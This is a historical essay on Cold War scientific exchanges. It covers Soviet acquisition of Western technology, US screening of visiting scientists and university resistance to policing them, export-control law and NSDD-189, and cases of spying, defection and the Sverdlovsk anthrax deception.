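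It is harder to say how many visitors were collecting for the Commission. The white paper found a rough correlation between the military research the Soviets wanted from a university and the number of Soviet-bloc visitors there with relevant backgrounds. But it acknowledged that little data showed that particular scientists had orders to collect anything. Scientists would tend to visit universities strong in their field even without instructions.

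The white paper's annex lists a nuclear weapons safety system among the several hundred Soviet projects that had benefited or would benefit from Western technology. It gives no details of what the system did or where the technology came from. The Pentagon counted it as a loss, even though a device that made an accidental Soviet explosion less likely would also have made Americans safer.

### What stolen knowledge was worth

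Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their radar and aviation industries about five years of development. They also estimated that acquired technology had saved the ministries for aviation and for armour and optics the equivalent of $800 million in research costs in 1976-80. The National Academies warned that officials who wrote such reports may have wanted to impress their superiors, and found a Pentagon study of the savings unconvincing.

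The Allen panel doubted that copying could bring the Soviet Union level with the West. It put the Soviet lag at 5 to 10 years in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that the gap was closing. Copying an advanced microchip required the whole manufacturing process, and the chip itself revealed little of that. American firms needed great care and a lot of time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the equipment and instructions. The panel thought that relying on Western designs might even have kept Soviet industry behind, because the designs were often out of date. It made an exception for a few machines, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, that could help a country produce many other things.

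The best quantitative evidence comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants sent home. The economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how industrial espionage affected the East German economy. Their 2017 working-paper version describes the data in detail. The database records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors to measure how much information each sector received.

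They then tested whether sectors that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output that a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They took account of how far behind each sector had started, and used patent applications to allow for each country's own research. The intelligence service might have collected more for sectors that were about to improve anyway, so they repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which the information should not have affected, and found no effect.

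The published estimate is that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The gain was substantial, but East German industry remained far behind. Sectors already close to West German standards benefited most. Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research, which fits the Allen panel's suspicion that copying can make a country dependent.

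This was mostly the work of recruited informants, many of them engineers in West German firms, so it is weak evidence of how much visiting scientists took home. It does show that an economy with the usual communist weaknesses could use stolen knowledge. A few high-quality items produced most of the gain. One good document could be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones, so a small share of acquisitions need not mean a small loss. For the Soviet Union, the share of the most significant items is therefore more useful than the share of all items. The Academy and the two committees accounted for an even smaller share of the most significant items than of the total.

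### How much the low figures prove

American investigators found few serious losses through the exchanges, but this is weak evidence that few occurred, because they had not looked hard and could seldom have traced what they found. Carlucci's letter strengthens the evidence slightly. He wanted to persuade sceptical scientists and had access to the classified files, so he probably chose the clearest cases he could make public. Of the about 1,770 Soviets whom IREX and its predecessor had brought to the United States by 1983, he named three, and he could not identify a weapon that any of them had improved. He may have had to keep better cases secret.

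The Farewell papers make the conclusion much stronger, at least for the equipment and documents that Soviet weapon designers asked for. Collectors, including the Academy's, had reasons to exaggerate, yet the papers still show the Academy's collectors obtaining a small share of what mattered most.

The papers are less informative about knowledge that nobody had listed. The Heritage Foundation argued that the volume of American scientific literature made it hard for Soviet readers to tell which lines of research were promising, and that working among American scientists helped them judge. A visitor might also bring home tacit knowledge, or use a machine that his own country lacked, as the climate modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov did with American supercomputers. The Commission's accounts would not necessarily include any of this.

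These hidden gains probably helped Soviet weapons of the time only modestly. Carlucci himself thought that Soviet basic research was excellent on the whole but that the Soviets were weak at putting technology into production, and the 1985 white paper reached much the same conclusion. A university laboratory is a poor place to learn how to mass-produce microchips or jet engines. For that the Soviets needed machinery and factory documents, which they mostly bought, smuggled or stole. Knowledge from universities would have been more dangerous in a field where research results could be used with little manufacturing.

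Screening also kept losses down, though it is hard to say by how much. Deutch and colleagues gave it as part of the reason exchanges had leaked so little, since the government had refused some programmes and changed many more. It can have made little difference to most visitors, because officials formally reviewed only about 7% of the programmes they screened and saw significant problems in about a third of those, or roughly 2% of the total. Screening affected long stays at universities more. According to Carlucci, reviewers recommended each year that at least half of the Soviet nominees for the university programme be refused their chosen topic or have their plans significantly changed. The CIA judged over a third of about 50 proposals completely unacceptable in each of two then-recent years.

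The programme behind the long visits had turned away or redirected many of the riskiest applicants, so its low losses are good evidence only about exchanges that concentrated on basic science and screened their visitors. Even then, the screening often failed. Gubin, Rozhdestvensky and Bachman all got through, and the metals project came back under another name. Privately arranged visits might have provided a comparison, because the government had little control over them and had not refused visas on grounds of technology loss. But they were much harder to monitor, so nobody knew how much technology was lost through them. The subpanel warned that past experience might be a poor guide if universities moved further into work with direct military applications.

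## Screening visitors and the universities' refusal to police them

Officials in Washington decided what each Soviet visitor could study and relied on his faculty hosts to keep him away from everything else. In the winter of 1981-82, several universities refused to do this. The dispute began over a few visitors and ended with a presidential directive on which research the government could restrict.

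### From nomination to approval

The exchange policy that Eisenhower approved in June 1956 already included safeguards. The intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on visits, and the FBI would handle counterintelligence. The CIA's informal history describes the committee that gave this advice, which the Commerce Department joined in 1959 because Commerce controlled exports of technical data. The Kennedy administration abolished the committee in 1963 because the president thought there were too many committees, but the same members continued under another name. In 1974 the United States Intelligence Board's *Interim Report of the Ad Hoc Intelligence Group on Exchanges* proposed making the committee permanent as the Committee on Exchanges, or COMEX.

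The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of the Corson panel, reprints letters that show how one nomination was handled. The Soviet Academy nominated Mikhail Gololobov, a research fellow at a chemical institute in Moscow, for a three-month visit. On 1 June 1981 the National Academy sent his biography to professors at five American universities, asked whether they would take him, and told them that the State Department had to approve the visit.

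In the 1970s, the intelligence committee advised the Department on how much technology the United States might lose through such a visit and how much intelligence it might gain. The military advised only on whether the itinerary would bring the visitor into contact with work under a Defense Department contract. The FBI advised the Department through a separate channel. The Department could then reject the visit, approve it, or, as it usually did, ask for changes to the topic and itinerary.

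It cleared Gololobov in November 1981 on two conditions. He was to have no access to anything the Defense Department funded, and his hosts at MIT were to keep him away from genetic engineering, nutritional research and the possible production of food supplements. The National Academy passed these conditions on to the professors in December.

Gololobov's prospective host at MIT, Nevin Scrimshaw, was a nutrition scientist, so he would have had little left to show him. Scrimshaw called the idea "so outrageous as to be incredible", and MIT's provost told the National Academy that the university could neither accept the restrictions nor enforce them. Less was at stake than the letters suggest, because by then Gololobov was due to spend all three months at Purdue and would visit MIT only if the Academy managed to extend his stay.

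Two very different figures for how often reviewers objected can both be true, because they cover different groups. COMEX formally reviewed few of the programmes it screened and saw significant problems in only about 2% of them, by the count of Deutch and colleagues. Carlucci's figure for the university exchange was at least half. Several thousand Soviets a year entered the United States under some kind of exchange, but the university exchange had only about 50 nominees, who wanted long stays. If COMEX screened 1,500 programmes a year, for example, 2% would be 30, enough to include all 25 or so of Carlucci's problem cases.

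Reviewers also had concerns about all 25 scientists the Soviets nominated for the interacademy exchange in 1980, according to Carlucci's letter, which the CIA circulated. They saw a significant risk of losing critical technology in 11 of the scientists' topics and had lesser concerns about the other 14. So the 2% figure is weak evidence about research visits, which are the closest parallel to hosting a rival's AI researchers.

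The low rate of formal review may also reflect a lack of staff. In 1974 the United States Intelligence Board heard that contacts with the Soviet Union had expanded greatly while some departments had cut the staff who monitored them. The Corson panel found shortages again in 1982, but it feared they would lead to refusals. It argued in the National Academies' *Improving the Current System* that officials would find it safest to say no when they could not judge what a visit would give away.

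### Umnov and Stanford

Nikolay Umnov was a Soviet robotics expert who apparently worked on walking machines. His three-month programme under the interacademy exchange was to take him to Stanford, Wisconsin, Auburn and Ohio State. In January 1982, the State Department said he could see only what was already in the open literature, according to the Associated Press' *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982). He was to stick to the mechanical theory of how robots move and stay away from control units, programming techniques and companies.

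Stanford refused to police its visitors. Its vice-provost, Gerald Lieberman, said that thousands of visiting scholars had free access to the university's programmes every year, and that policing them would disrupt research even if Stanford had the means. Bernard Roth, the mechanical engineer who was to host Umnov, called the restrictions "absurd" and thought the machines had very little military use. Umnov's hosts at Wisconsin said they would withdraw their acceptance too.

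Umnov was to spend six weeks at Ohio State, but Robert McGhee was willing to accept the restrictions there for only two or three days. His answer suggests that the long stays that worried officials most were also the hardest to supervise, because a professor who could accompany a guest for a weekend could not watch a colleague down the corridor for six weeks.

*CIA Recruits More, Prof Says* (Cuneo, 1982) reported that after Stanford's refusal, the State Department told the National Academy to cancel Umnov's visit. The immediate effect of Stanford's stand for openness was to keep him from seeing anything there.

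The Academy had meanwhile stopped sending letters with such conditions, and in February the Department offered new terms. Senger reported in *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist* that Umnov could now see research "intended to result in openly available documents" or meant for lectures and seminars. He still could not visit companies. Stanford accepted, and Lieberman said it would treat Umnov like any other foreign visitor.

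The February terms removed most of the policing that the January terms would have required. Roth would no longer have to separate published from unpublished results in every project that Umnov saw, and he could show Umnov almost anything on a campus where researchers expected to publish their work.

Umnov probably never came. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reported in September that the State Department had seemed to relent but then refused him a visa. This is hard to reconcile with what Deutch and colleagues had written earlier in 1982, that the government had not refused visas over technology loss. The refusal may have come after they wrote, or the Department may have given another reason. The National Academies also noted that officials had not settled whether they could refuse a visa over technology loss.

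### McCarthy's case for restrictions

Some of Stanford's roboticists disagreed with the university. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Tom Binford ran the Computer Science Department's robotics work, which the Defense Department partly funded. They wanted to keep Umnov out of their laboratory and withhold its unpublished reports from him.

McCarthy knew Soviet computing well. His attempt to collaborate with Andrei Ershov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, broke down because Soviet law did not let Ershov put unpublished science in a letter. In an online discussion with colleagues about the Associated Press story, McCarthy called Stanford's claim that restrictions were impractical "phoney". He pointed out that a university office drew up visitors' schedules and could easily leave a laboratory off. He acknowledged that somebody might still tell Umnov everything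 in the coffee shop, but thought the State Department would probably get most of what it wanted. He added that Stanford was already restricting access to research, since companies that paid for its new Center for Integrated Systems would get special privileges.

McCarthy and Binford wanted to delay Soviet access to American robotics without classifying the field, because they thought classification would slow American work more than Soviet work. They expected everything important to be published eventually, but thought Soviet engineers would get it later without reports and personal contact. This is plausible, given how long Western physicists took to match the Soviet sapphire measurements without visiting Moscow. But a delay is most valuable when a technology is close to military use, and McCarthy and Binford described the military applications of robotics as eventual. McCarthy also conceded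 that walking machines were the one part of robotics in which Soviet engineers had done something substantial. One of his colleagues asked whether the United States might therefore gain more from Umnov's visit than the Soviet Union would.

Their second reason was that turning Umnov away would send a signal to Soviet officials. Officials who were not roboticists could not judge what he had learned, and he had an interest in making his trip sound useful, but they would understand that an American laboratory had refused him. Gurii Marchuk, who headed the State Committee for Science and Technology, had visited Stanford and would notice the difference. He might conclude that American anger about Afghanistan and Poland went beyond the Reagan administration. That was possible, but the message was easy to misread. From Moscow, a protest by two professors would have looked much like another State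 Department restriction. The National Academy had also been sending a clearer message since 1980 by suspending joint meetings, and Sakharov was still in exile.

Bargaining power was a better reason. McCarthy recalled that in the 1960s the State Department had kept Soviet visitors out of Pittsburgh until Americans could visit Novosibirsk, then a closed city. Americans got in before any other foreigners, including those from Soviet allies. That was a specific trade, like the one IREX used to win the dispute over rent. McCarthy and Binford wanted the Soviets to be more forthcoming about their research, but did not name an institute that Americans should be able to visit in return. The Novosibirsk example supports bargaining by a government that can make such a trade more than it supports a ban by one laboratory.

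It is unclear how much of this McCarthy said outside his department. Apart from the discussion with colleagues, his texts about Umnov survive as files from his computer account, and none contains a record that anyone sent it. The *Faculty Statement on Soviet Visitors* (1982), which urged Stanford to negotiate with the government, is unsigned and exists in several versions. In an early draft, the writer asked colleagues whether they could support it and whether it was fit to show to Lieberman.

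The wording of the *Faculty Statement* softened. The version saved on 4 February said that treating Soviet visitors as the Soviets treated Americans would show that "we understand what is being done and will not tolerate it". By 13 March, it said only that this would show Americans would protect their own interests. The March version still includes the complaint that Stanford would not negotiate, although Stanford had accepted the new terms in February. Its demands also fall short of what McCarthy and Binford wanted, since it rules out limits on what people said in seminars, wrote in reports or taught in class.

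### Qi Yulu and deemed exports

In the autumn of 1981, the State Department asked several universities to monitor visiting Chinese students. Harvard refused, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985). The best-documented case involved Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar who studied computer software at the University of Minnesota.

On 30 September Keith Powell of the State Department wrote to Qi's professor. He suggested that Qi have no access to source code or its development, computer hardware design data, or any unpublished government-funded work. He also suggested that Qi mostly take courses, with "minimal involvement in applied research", and that the professor notify the Department before Qi visited any industrial or research facility. Powell wrote that Qi should have as full an academic programme as possible within those limits.

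Minnesota's president, Peter Magrath, replied that the university did no classified research but had unpublished government-funded research all over the campus, and that Powell's letter would keep Qi away from all of that research. To comply with the letter's terms on research facilities, he wrote, the university could either confine Qi to the student union or contact the Department several times a day about where on campus he was going.

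Powell then retreated, writing in November that he had only wanted the professor to call him and that he would change the format of his letters. He still wanted details of Qi's programme, and he explained the legal basis for asking. The export laws covered technical data as well as goods, and releasing such data to a foreigner counted as an export. A Chinese student might therefore need a licence to learn something that a Canadian in the same programme could learn freely. Magrath was unmoved. He cited federal and state privacy laws and asked what authority overrode them.

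Powell was describing what the law now calls a deemed export. When a foreigner in the United States sees controlled equipment or hears controlled technical information, the law can treat that as sending the information abroad. Under the 1982 rules for goods and data with both civilian and military uses, releasing data inside the country counted as an export if the person releasing it knew it would go abroad. The weapons rules at the time were stricter and covered any disclosure of controlled data to a foreign national.

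The rules on civilian technology exempted most academic work. The exemptions covered published information, scientific data with no direct and significant connection to industrial processes, and most university teaching. The main exception was contract research directly related to industrial design or production. Congressman George Brown, who had proposed the one-year halt to Soviet visits in 1980, doubted that the wider system could work. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Restriction of scholarly freedom on university campuses*, he asked how the system could work if a Frenchman could talk to a Chinese scientist at a conference but an American could not talk to either.

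The government relied on persuasion partly because its legal position was weak. The Constitution protects scientific speech, including speech to foreigners. To avoid a conflict with free speech, a federal appeals court had ruled in 1978 that the weapons rules covered only data directly related to specific military articles. The Justice Department had also advised that using export rules against ordinary scientific communication might often be unconstitutional.

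Persuasion often worked when the government approached professors rather than university presidents. From January 1982 until the Corson panel reported that year, the Commerce Department wrote to 40 professors who were hosting visitors from restricted countries. The government said steps were taken in every case to ensure that the visitors received only exempt information. Public refusals came mostly from university leaders, who had principles and legal advice to consider. In February 1981, the presidents of Stanford, MIT, Caltech, Cornell and the University of California jointly protested to three cabinet secretaries. Clark (1982), in *Shapiro*, reported that the president of Michigan, where Gubin had studied, also refused to restrict scholars from communist countries after FBI agents asked about a Soviet mathematician on campus visits.

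The restrictions on Chinese scholars also fit poorly with the US policy at the time of improving relations with China. About 6,000 Chinese students were in the United States, with the government's encouragement. The Corson panel thought China could make much less military use of advanced technology than the Soviet Union could, and saw little danger that China would work with Soviet intelligence. The panel recommended lighter controls on Chinese visitors.

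### Conferences

Export controls could also stop a scientist from attending a conference or an American from speaking at one. Carlucci wrote that the Zimmer affair led the Carter administration to bar Soviet-bloc scientists from the 1980 conferences on bubble memory and lasers, and that a subsequent review produced an official policy of restricting Soviet attendance at American conferences.

Zimmer's case did little to justify that remedy. According to Carlucci, whose account of Zimmer's part in the affair seems to be the only public one, Zimmer visited laboratories and passed on what he learned there. He was also Hungarian, and the travel restrictions that applied to Soviet visitors did not cover East Europeans. Ackland and Atlas noted that the ban came only weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan, so the administration may also have had political reasons for it.

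The government went further in August 1982, when the Defense Department had more than 90 of some 500 papers withdrawn from an optical engineering meeting in San Diego that four Soviet scientists were attending. None of the papers was classified, and many authors learned of the withdrawals only when they arrived. A Pentagon official, Stephen Bryen, said the action had averted "a significant security disaster". It also prevented scientists from about thirty countries, including the United States, from hearing the papers. The 1980 bans had left scientists who weren't banned free to attend and speak.

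By October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson, representatives of 12 scientific associations with more than two million members had pledged to leave papers unpresented rather than screen their audiences.

### The Corson panel's criteria and the 1985 directive

The Corson panel tried to define the small area in which restrictions on unclassified university research made sense. It would allow them only when a technology met all four of these conditions:

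- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source of information about it, or other friendly countries that had it controlled it equally well.

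Umnov's visit would almost certainly have failed this test, because walking robots offered no near-term military benefit and the Soviets were already doing good work on them. Even where a project met all four conditions, the panel preferred limited contract terms to classification. These terms could bar citizens of named countries from the project, but not from the building or from courses. They could also give the government 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish.

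Ackland and Atlas reported that major universities had declined to join a $225 million Pentagon programme on advanced electronics because its contract terms limited publication and the participation of foreigners.

The panel also wanted the Pentagon to cut its list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to 700 pages and included materials in wide commercial use, such as rare-earth magnets. It proposed an academic advisory group for COMEX, so that people who understood research would help judge the visits. It found that the government had not kept adequate data on how many exchange visits it had disallowed or how often its controls had been warranted.

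The panel was more positive about a voluntary arrangement in cryptography, the science of codes. When researchers submitted a paper that might be sensitive to a journal, they also sent it to the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had reviewed about 50 papers and settled its few concerns amicably. But the National Academies doubted that this would work in most fields. Cryptographers were few and understood the military importance of their results, and the NSA had experts who could tell which papers mattered.

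President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), of 21 September 1985, adopted a simpler rule. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, defined as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government should classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict the conduct or reporting of that research unless a statute provides for it. Like the revised terms for Umnov, this test depends on whether researchers mean to publish.

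The directive does not oblige the government to issue a visa, so officials can still keep a scientist out of the country. Some critics of the earlier policy preferred that. During a 1986 dispute over Soviet access to university computer centres, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Brother Wins Another* argued that the government should refuse a visa to a scholar it considered dangerous instead of letting him in and making universities keep him out of the centres. That would spare professors from acting as guards. But a refusal also prevents any good the visit might have done, and under the revised terms Umnov could at least have worked with Roth.

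Congress can also narrow the protection. In about 1999, it moved some research from the Commerce Department's rules, which exempted fundamental research, to the State Department's stricter rules on weapons, partly because of an alleged spying case at Los Alamos. A Stanford researcher told Stanford News that the new restrictions were "a lot more onerous" than anything before. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive itself in November 2001, and no later president appears to have rescinded it.

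## Travelling scientists who spied, defected or became reformers

American officials judged Soviet visitors mainly by what they planned to study, so Oleg Kalugin, who came to New York in September 1958 for a year at Columbia University's journalism school, seemed harmless. Before he went home, he had recruited an engineer who worked on rocket fuel. Alexander Yakovlev, one of the three other Soviet students at Columbia that year, later became an architect of glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. Neither man was a scientist, but people who argue about exchanges can easily cite Kalugin as a warning and Yakovlev as the programme's greatest success.

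### Two students at Columbia

In *Spymaster*, Kalugin (2009) describes how the KGB prepared him for the exchange when he had just finished two years at its intelligence school. It gave him a false past as a philology graduate of Leningrad University and sent him there for a month to learn his way around and choose a topic for a thesis he never wrote. The New York Times repeated this cover story in a friendly profile. By Kalugin's count, half of the eighteen Soviet students who came that year were KGB or GRU officers, and the others could be relied on to help. The four at Columbia were two KGB officers, one GRU officer, and Yakovlev, whom the Communist Party's Central Committee had sent.

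Kalugin's orders were to improve his English, buy good maps, make friends and recruit nobody. But in August 1959, after his courses had ended, he recruited a source while working as a guide at a Soviet exhibition in Manhattan. A Russian émigré and his Chinese wife stopped him on Broadway. The man, whom the KGB code-named Cook, worked on solid rocket fuel for the Thiokol company and thought the Soviet Union was not communist enough. Within days Cook had handed over a description of the fuel technology, a CIA paper on the Soviet chemical industry and a test tube of the fuel. KGB headquarters suspected an FBI trap, but about a month later it told Kalugin that the material was priceless.

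The story rests on Kalugin's word, and he has not always told it the same way. In an interview for BackStory's *Live and Let Spy*, he said he bumped into an American with access to secrets, apparently the same man, on the Columbia campus. If the memoir is right, he met Cook through the exhibition, not the university. Cook also agreed to help without hesitation, so he might well have found another Soviet officer if Kalugin had stayed at home. More than a hundred KGB officers worked in New York at the Soviet mission to the United Nations. Kalugin never found as good a source in his next five years in the city, and he writes that the KGB's best American agents were volunteers.

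Yakovlev's case is harder to judge. He was a wounded veteran whom Kalugin at first found provincial and not very bright. At the end of the year he told American reporters that the two peoples could live in peace, and that he had doubted this before he came. He may have meant it, but a party official would also have been expected to say so while Khrushchev was promoting peaceful coexistence. Kalugin remembered him as doctrinaire and deeply sceptical of capitalism, though clearly impressed by what he had seen.

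Yakovlev studied at Columbia about 25 years before glasnost. He spent ten of the years in between as ambassador to Canada, where he got to know Gorbachev when Gorbachev visited in 1983, and he was still publishing attacks on American foreign policy in the mid-1980s. His time at Columbia may have given him doubts that he kept to himself, but his years in Canada and long experience inside the party could explain his views at least as well. His influence also depended on Gorbachev, who had not studied in the United States.

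Kalugin also became a critic of the Soviet system. In 1990, as a retired general, he publicly criticised the KGB, and he later settled in America. He does not credit the exchange with changing his views. The poverty he saw in Harlem and the Bowery "actually strengthened my faith in Communism", he writes, and a tour of the Midwest gave him only a brief twinge of doubt. He broke with the KGB after trying to help Cook, who had moved to Moscow and got into trouble with the agency.

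The pair shows that hosts in 1958 had no good way to tell a future reformer from a spy. A rule against visitors with party or intelligence connections would have kept out both men. But they were chosen as examples here because they became famous, and the other students who came that year are mostly forgotten, so the two cases cannot show how often either outcome happened.

### The physicist who would not go home

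Moscow cancelled its exchange with the University of Toronto in January 1971 because the university employed a physicist who had defected. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* says he defected in 1966 and held a nonacademic post, but does not name him. He was almost certainly Boris Dotsenko, a nuclear physicist from Kyiv University who arrived in Canada late in 1966 and asked for asylum in 1967. Siromskyi (2018), in *Measures Are Taken to Return to the Homeland*, reconstructs his case from archives, including those of the KGB.

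Dotsenko went to the University of Alberta for a ten-month stay and applied for asylum in the eighth month. Soviet diplomats met him in September 1967 with a Canadian immigration official present. He wept several times but refused to go back. His wife then wrote to him about their two small daughters, and his mother wrote letters that blamed his decision on a head injury from the war. Siromskyi suspects that the KGB was involved in the mother's letters. KGB officers concluded that Dotsenko disliked the Soviet system, saw no future for himself as a scientist and had an unhappy marriage. Dotsenko himself put the professional reasons first.

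Kyiv's rector warned Alberta that the exchange was in danger and accused "hostile forces" of exploiting it. Alberta's president replied that he had pressed Dotsenko to return, because staying broke the agreement between the two universities, and listed the visits that each side should cancel. The exchange ended, and at first no Canadian university would hire Dotsenko. Mathisen (2023), in *The Cold War Comes to a Yellowknife Public School*, reports that Dotsenko thought the universities were punishing him for endangering the exchange. He taught science to twelve- and thirteen-year-olds in northern Canada for two years before Toronto gave him a research job.

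Alberta had tried to send him back and Toronto kept him on, but both lost their exchanges. Alberta's attempt to appease Kyiv may have failed because the university could not give the Soviets what they wanted. Only the Canadian government could have deported him, and it held that people may choose where to live. Toronto lost little by keeping him, since its exchange was small.

Dotsenko also said that a senior party official had asked him to befriend Canadian scientists, get himself invited back and then pass on information. The official hinted that Moscow could help him win a Nobel Prize. Dotsenko is the only source for this, and he had a reason to stress that he had rejected spying, because some Canadians thought he was a Soviet agent. Still, the plan resembles Kalugin's instructions, which also called for making friends before seeking secrets.

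The West seems to have learned little about Soviet weapons from his defection, although he had studied intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Siromskyi found that the CIA had collected abstracts of the defector's papers and press reports about him, but describes no secrets that the defector passed on.

### Zakharov and Daniloff

A country that caught a visitor spying had to consider its own citizens in the visitor's country. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennady Zakharov, a Soviet physicist who worked for the United Nations in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Suspicions*, he had approached a computer science student at Queens College in 1983 and offered to pay for research on robotics and computing. The student told the FBI and kept meeting him. For two years Zakharov mostly got unclassified material, much of it stolen from libraries. After the student took a job at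 a firm that made parts for military aircraft engines and radars, Zakharov asked for its documents. In May 1986 the two signed an agreement on a subway platform for ten years of spying.

The Soviet Union usually left such work to diplomats, whom the United States could only expel. Zakharov had no diplomatic immunity, and American officials feared that letting him go would encourage Moscow to use more people like him. They knew that the Soviets might retaliate, as they had in 1978 by arresting an American businessman, but several later arrests of Soviet-bloc spies had brought no such response, and one official called the case "routine".

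A week after Zakharov's arrest, the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of U.S. News & World Report, moments after a Soviet friend pushed a package into his hands. The KGB said the package contained secret maps and photographs, and held him in prison for 13 days. Washington ordered 25 Soviets to leave the Soviet mission to the United Nations and insisted that the two cases had nothing in common, but then made a deal that covered both. The Los Angeles Times' *Daniloff Freed as Part of a Wider Soviet Deal* reported that Daniloff flew out on 29 September, Zakharov was to plead no contest and go home, and Moscow would free the dissident physicist Yuri Orlov. The United States also agreed to reconsider some of the expulsions. On the day Daniloff reached home, the two governments announced that Reagan and Gorbachev would meet in Iceland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The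 Impasse Ends*.

Neither man was on an academic exchange, and the quarrel did little lasting damage to relations. Earlier governments had handled similar cases more quietly. The Washington Post's *Quiet Diplomacy Eased Previous Spy Tensions* (1986) describes one from February 1972, when the FBI arrested a Soviet translator at the United Nations while negotiators were finishing two arms agreements. A private compromise kept the dispute from growing.

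But the Soviets had shown that they would respond to a scientist's arrest by seizing someone uninvolved, and a visiting scholar would have suited their purpose as well as a journalist. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* says the KGB arrested a Yale professor, Frederick Barghoorn, without justification in 1963. The Inter-University Committee was preparing to bring its scholars home and close its campuses to Soviet scholars when Moscow released him. An open country is at a disadvantage in such disputes if it arrests only people it has evidence against and its rival will arrest anyone useful.

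### What the Sverdlovsk doctors told their American colleagues

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected spores had escaped from the laboratory, which would have meant the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that the Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, to help assess the evidence.

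Meselson tried to settle the matter by talking to the doctors. He nearly brought some of them to the United States in 1983, but the plan collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. In August 1986 he spent four days in Moscow with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. The Soviet health ministry supported the trip and briefed him only in Moscow, according to *Discussion with Dr. Matthew Messelsen, Harvard University* (1986). He told American diplomats afterwards that he could not know whether the story was true but that it seemed coherent. The embassy's account, *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson*, adds that he did not feel the doctors were following a script.

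Three of the Soviet doctors toured the United States in April 1988 and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists at the National Academy, Johns Hopkins and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They reported how many patients were admitted each day and classed 79 of the 96 cases as intestinal. One of them, Vladimir Nikiforov, showed colour autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the article, complained in the same issue that the American government "mechanically repeated" a discredited charge.

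The Soviet account was false, and the outbreak had come from the military site. Yet much of what the doctors presented was probably genuine, which helps explain why it persuaded people. They had treated the patients, and the photographs could have been real, because inhaled anthrax can spread in the blood and damage the intestines. Meselson explained in his own article that doctors can hardly tell inhaled from swallowed anthrax by symptoms alone. The clinical evidence, which the visitors could describe most fully, was therefore the least able to show how the patients had been infected.

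Meselson did show some caution. In the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (1988), he distinguished between a plausible explanation and a truthful one. He asked to visit the military laboratory, and a Soviet officer answered that any such visit would have to be reciprocal. Scientists also had some reason to distrust American officials, who had made a weak case that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. But by 1988 Meselson was publicly defending the Soviet account as plausible without having seen Sverdlovsk, and the doctors' apparent sincerity was not useful evidence about the cause.

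Better evidence came after the Soviet Union collapsed, from people who had not been on the tour. In August 1992, Meselson sent a draft paper to two pathologists who had examined victims in Sverdlovsk, describing their findings (Abramova and Grinberg, 1992). By the following spring, he had reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993). His team also worked in the city, and in 1994 it showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Scientific contact eventually exposed the truth, but only after researchers gained access to the place, the tissue and local witnesses, which the Soviet government had been able to withhold.

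### Pasechnik's defection

By then the West had known for several years that the Soviet programme was much larger than one laboratory. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a biological institute in Leningrad, travelled to France to do business with a maker of laboratory equipment. He contacted the British embassy in Paris, and officials took him to London. He told them that Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian network to which his institute belonged, employed thousands of people on biological weapons and had worked on plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

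Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States, and both governments kept it secret. In May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, and in June Margaret Thatcher and George Bush each raised the matter privately with Gorbachev. They were probably reluctant to accuse him openly while negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear weapons. Soviet officials denied that they had an offensive programme but eventually agreed to let in American and British experts, who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts had cleaned up in advance and evaded many questions, but the visitors knew what to look for and left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits.

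The academies' virology workshop had given the Americans no hint of Biopreparat. Meselson had asked directly about a suspected weapons accident in his meetings and was misled. This had less to do with the Americans' skill than with the position of the people they talked to. Pasechnik could speak because he was not going back. Soviet scientists who were going home had to protect their jobs and families, and probably their freedom, however much they liked their hosts.

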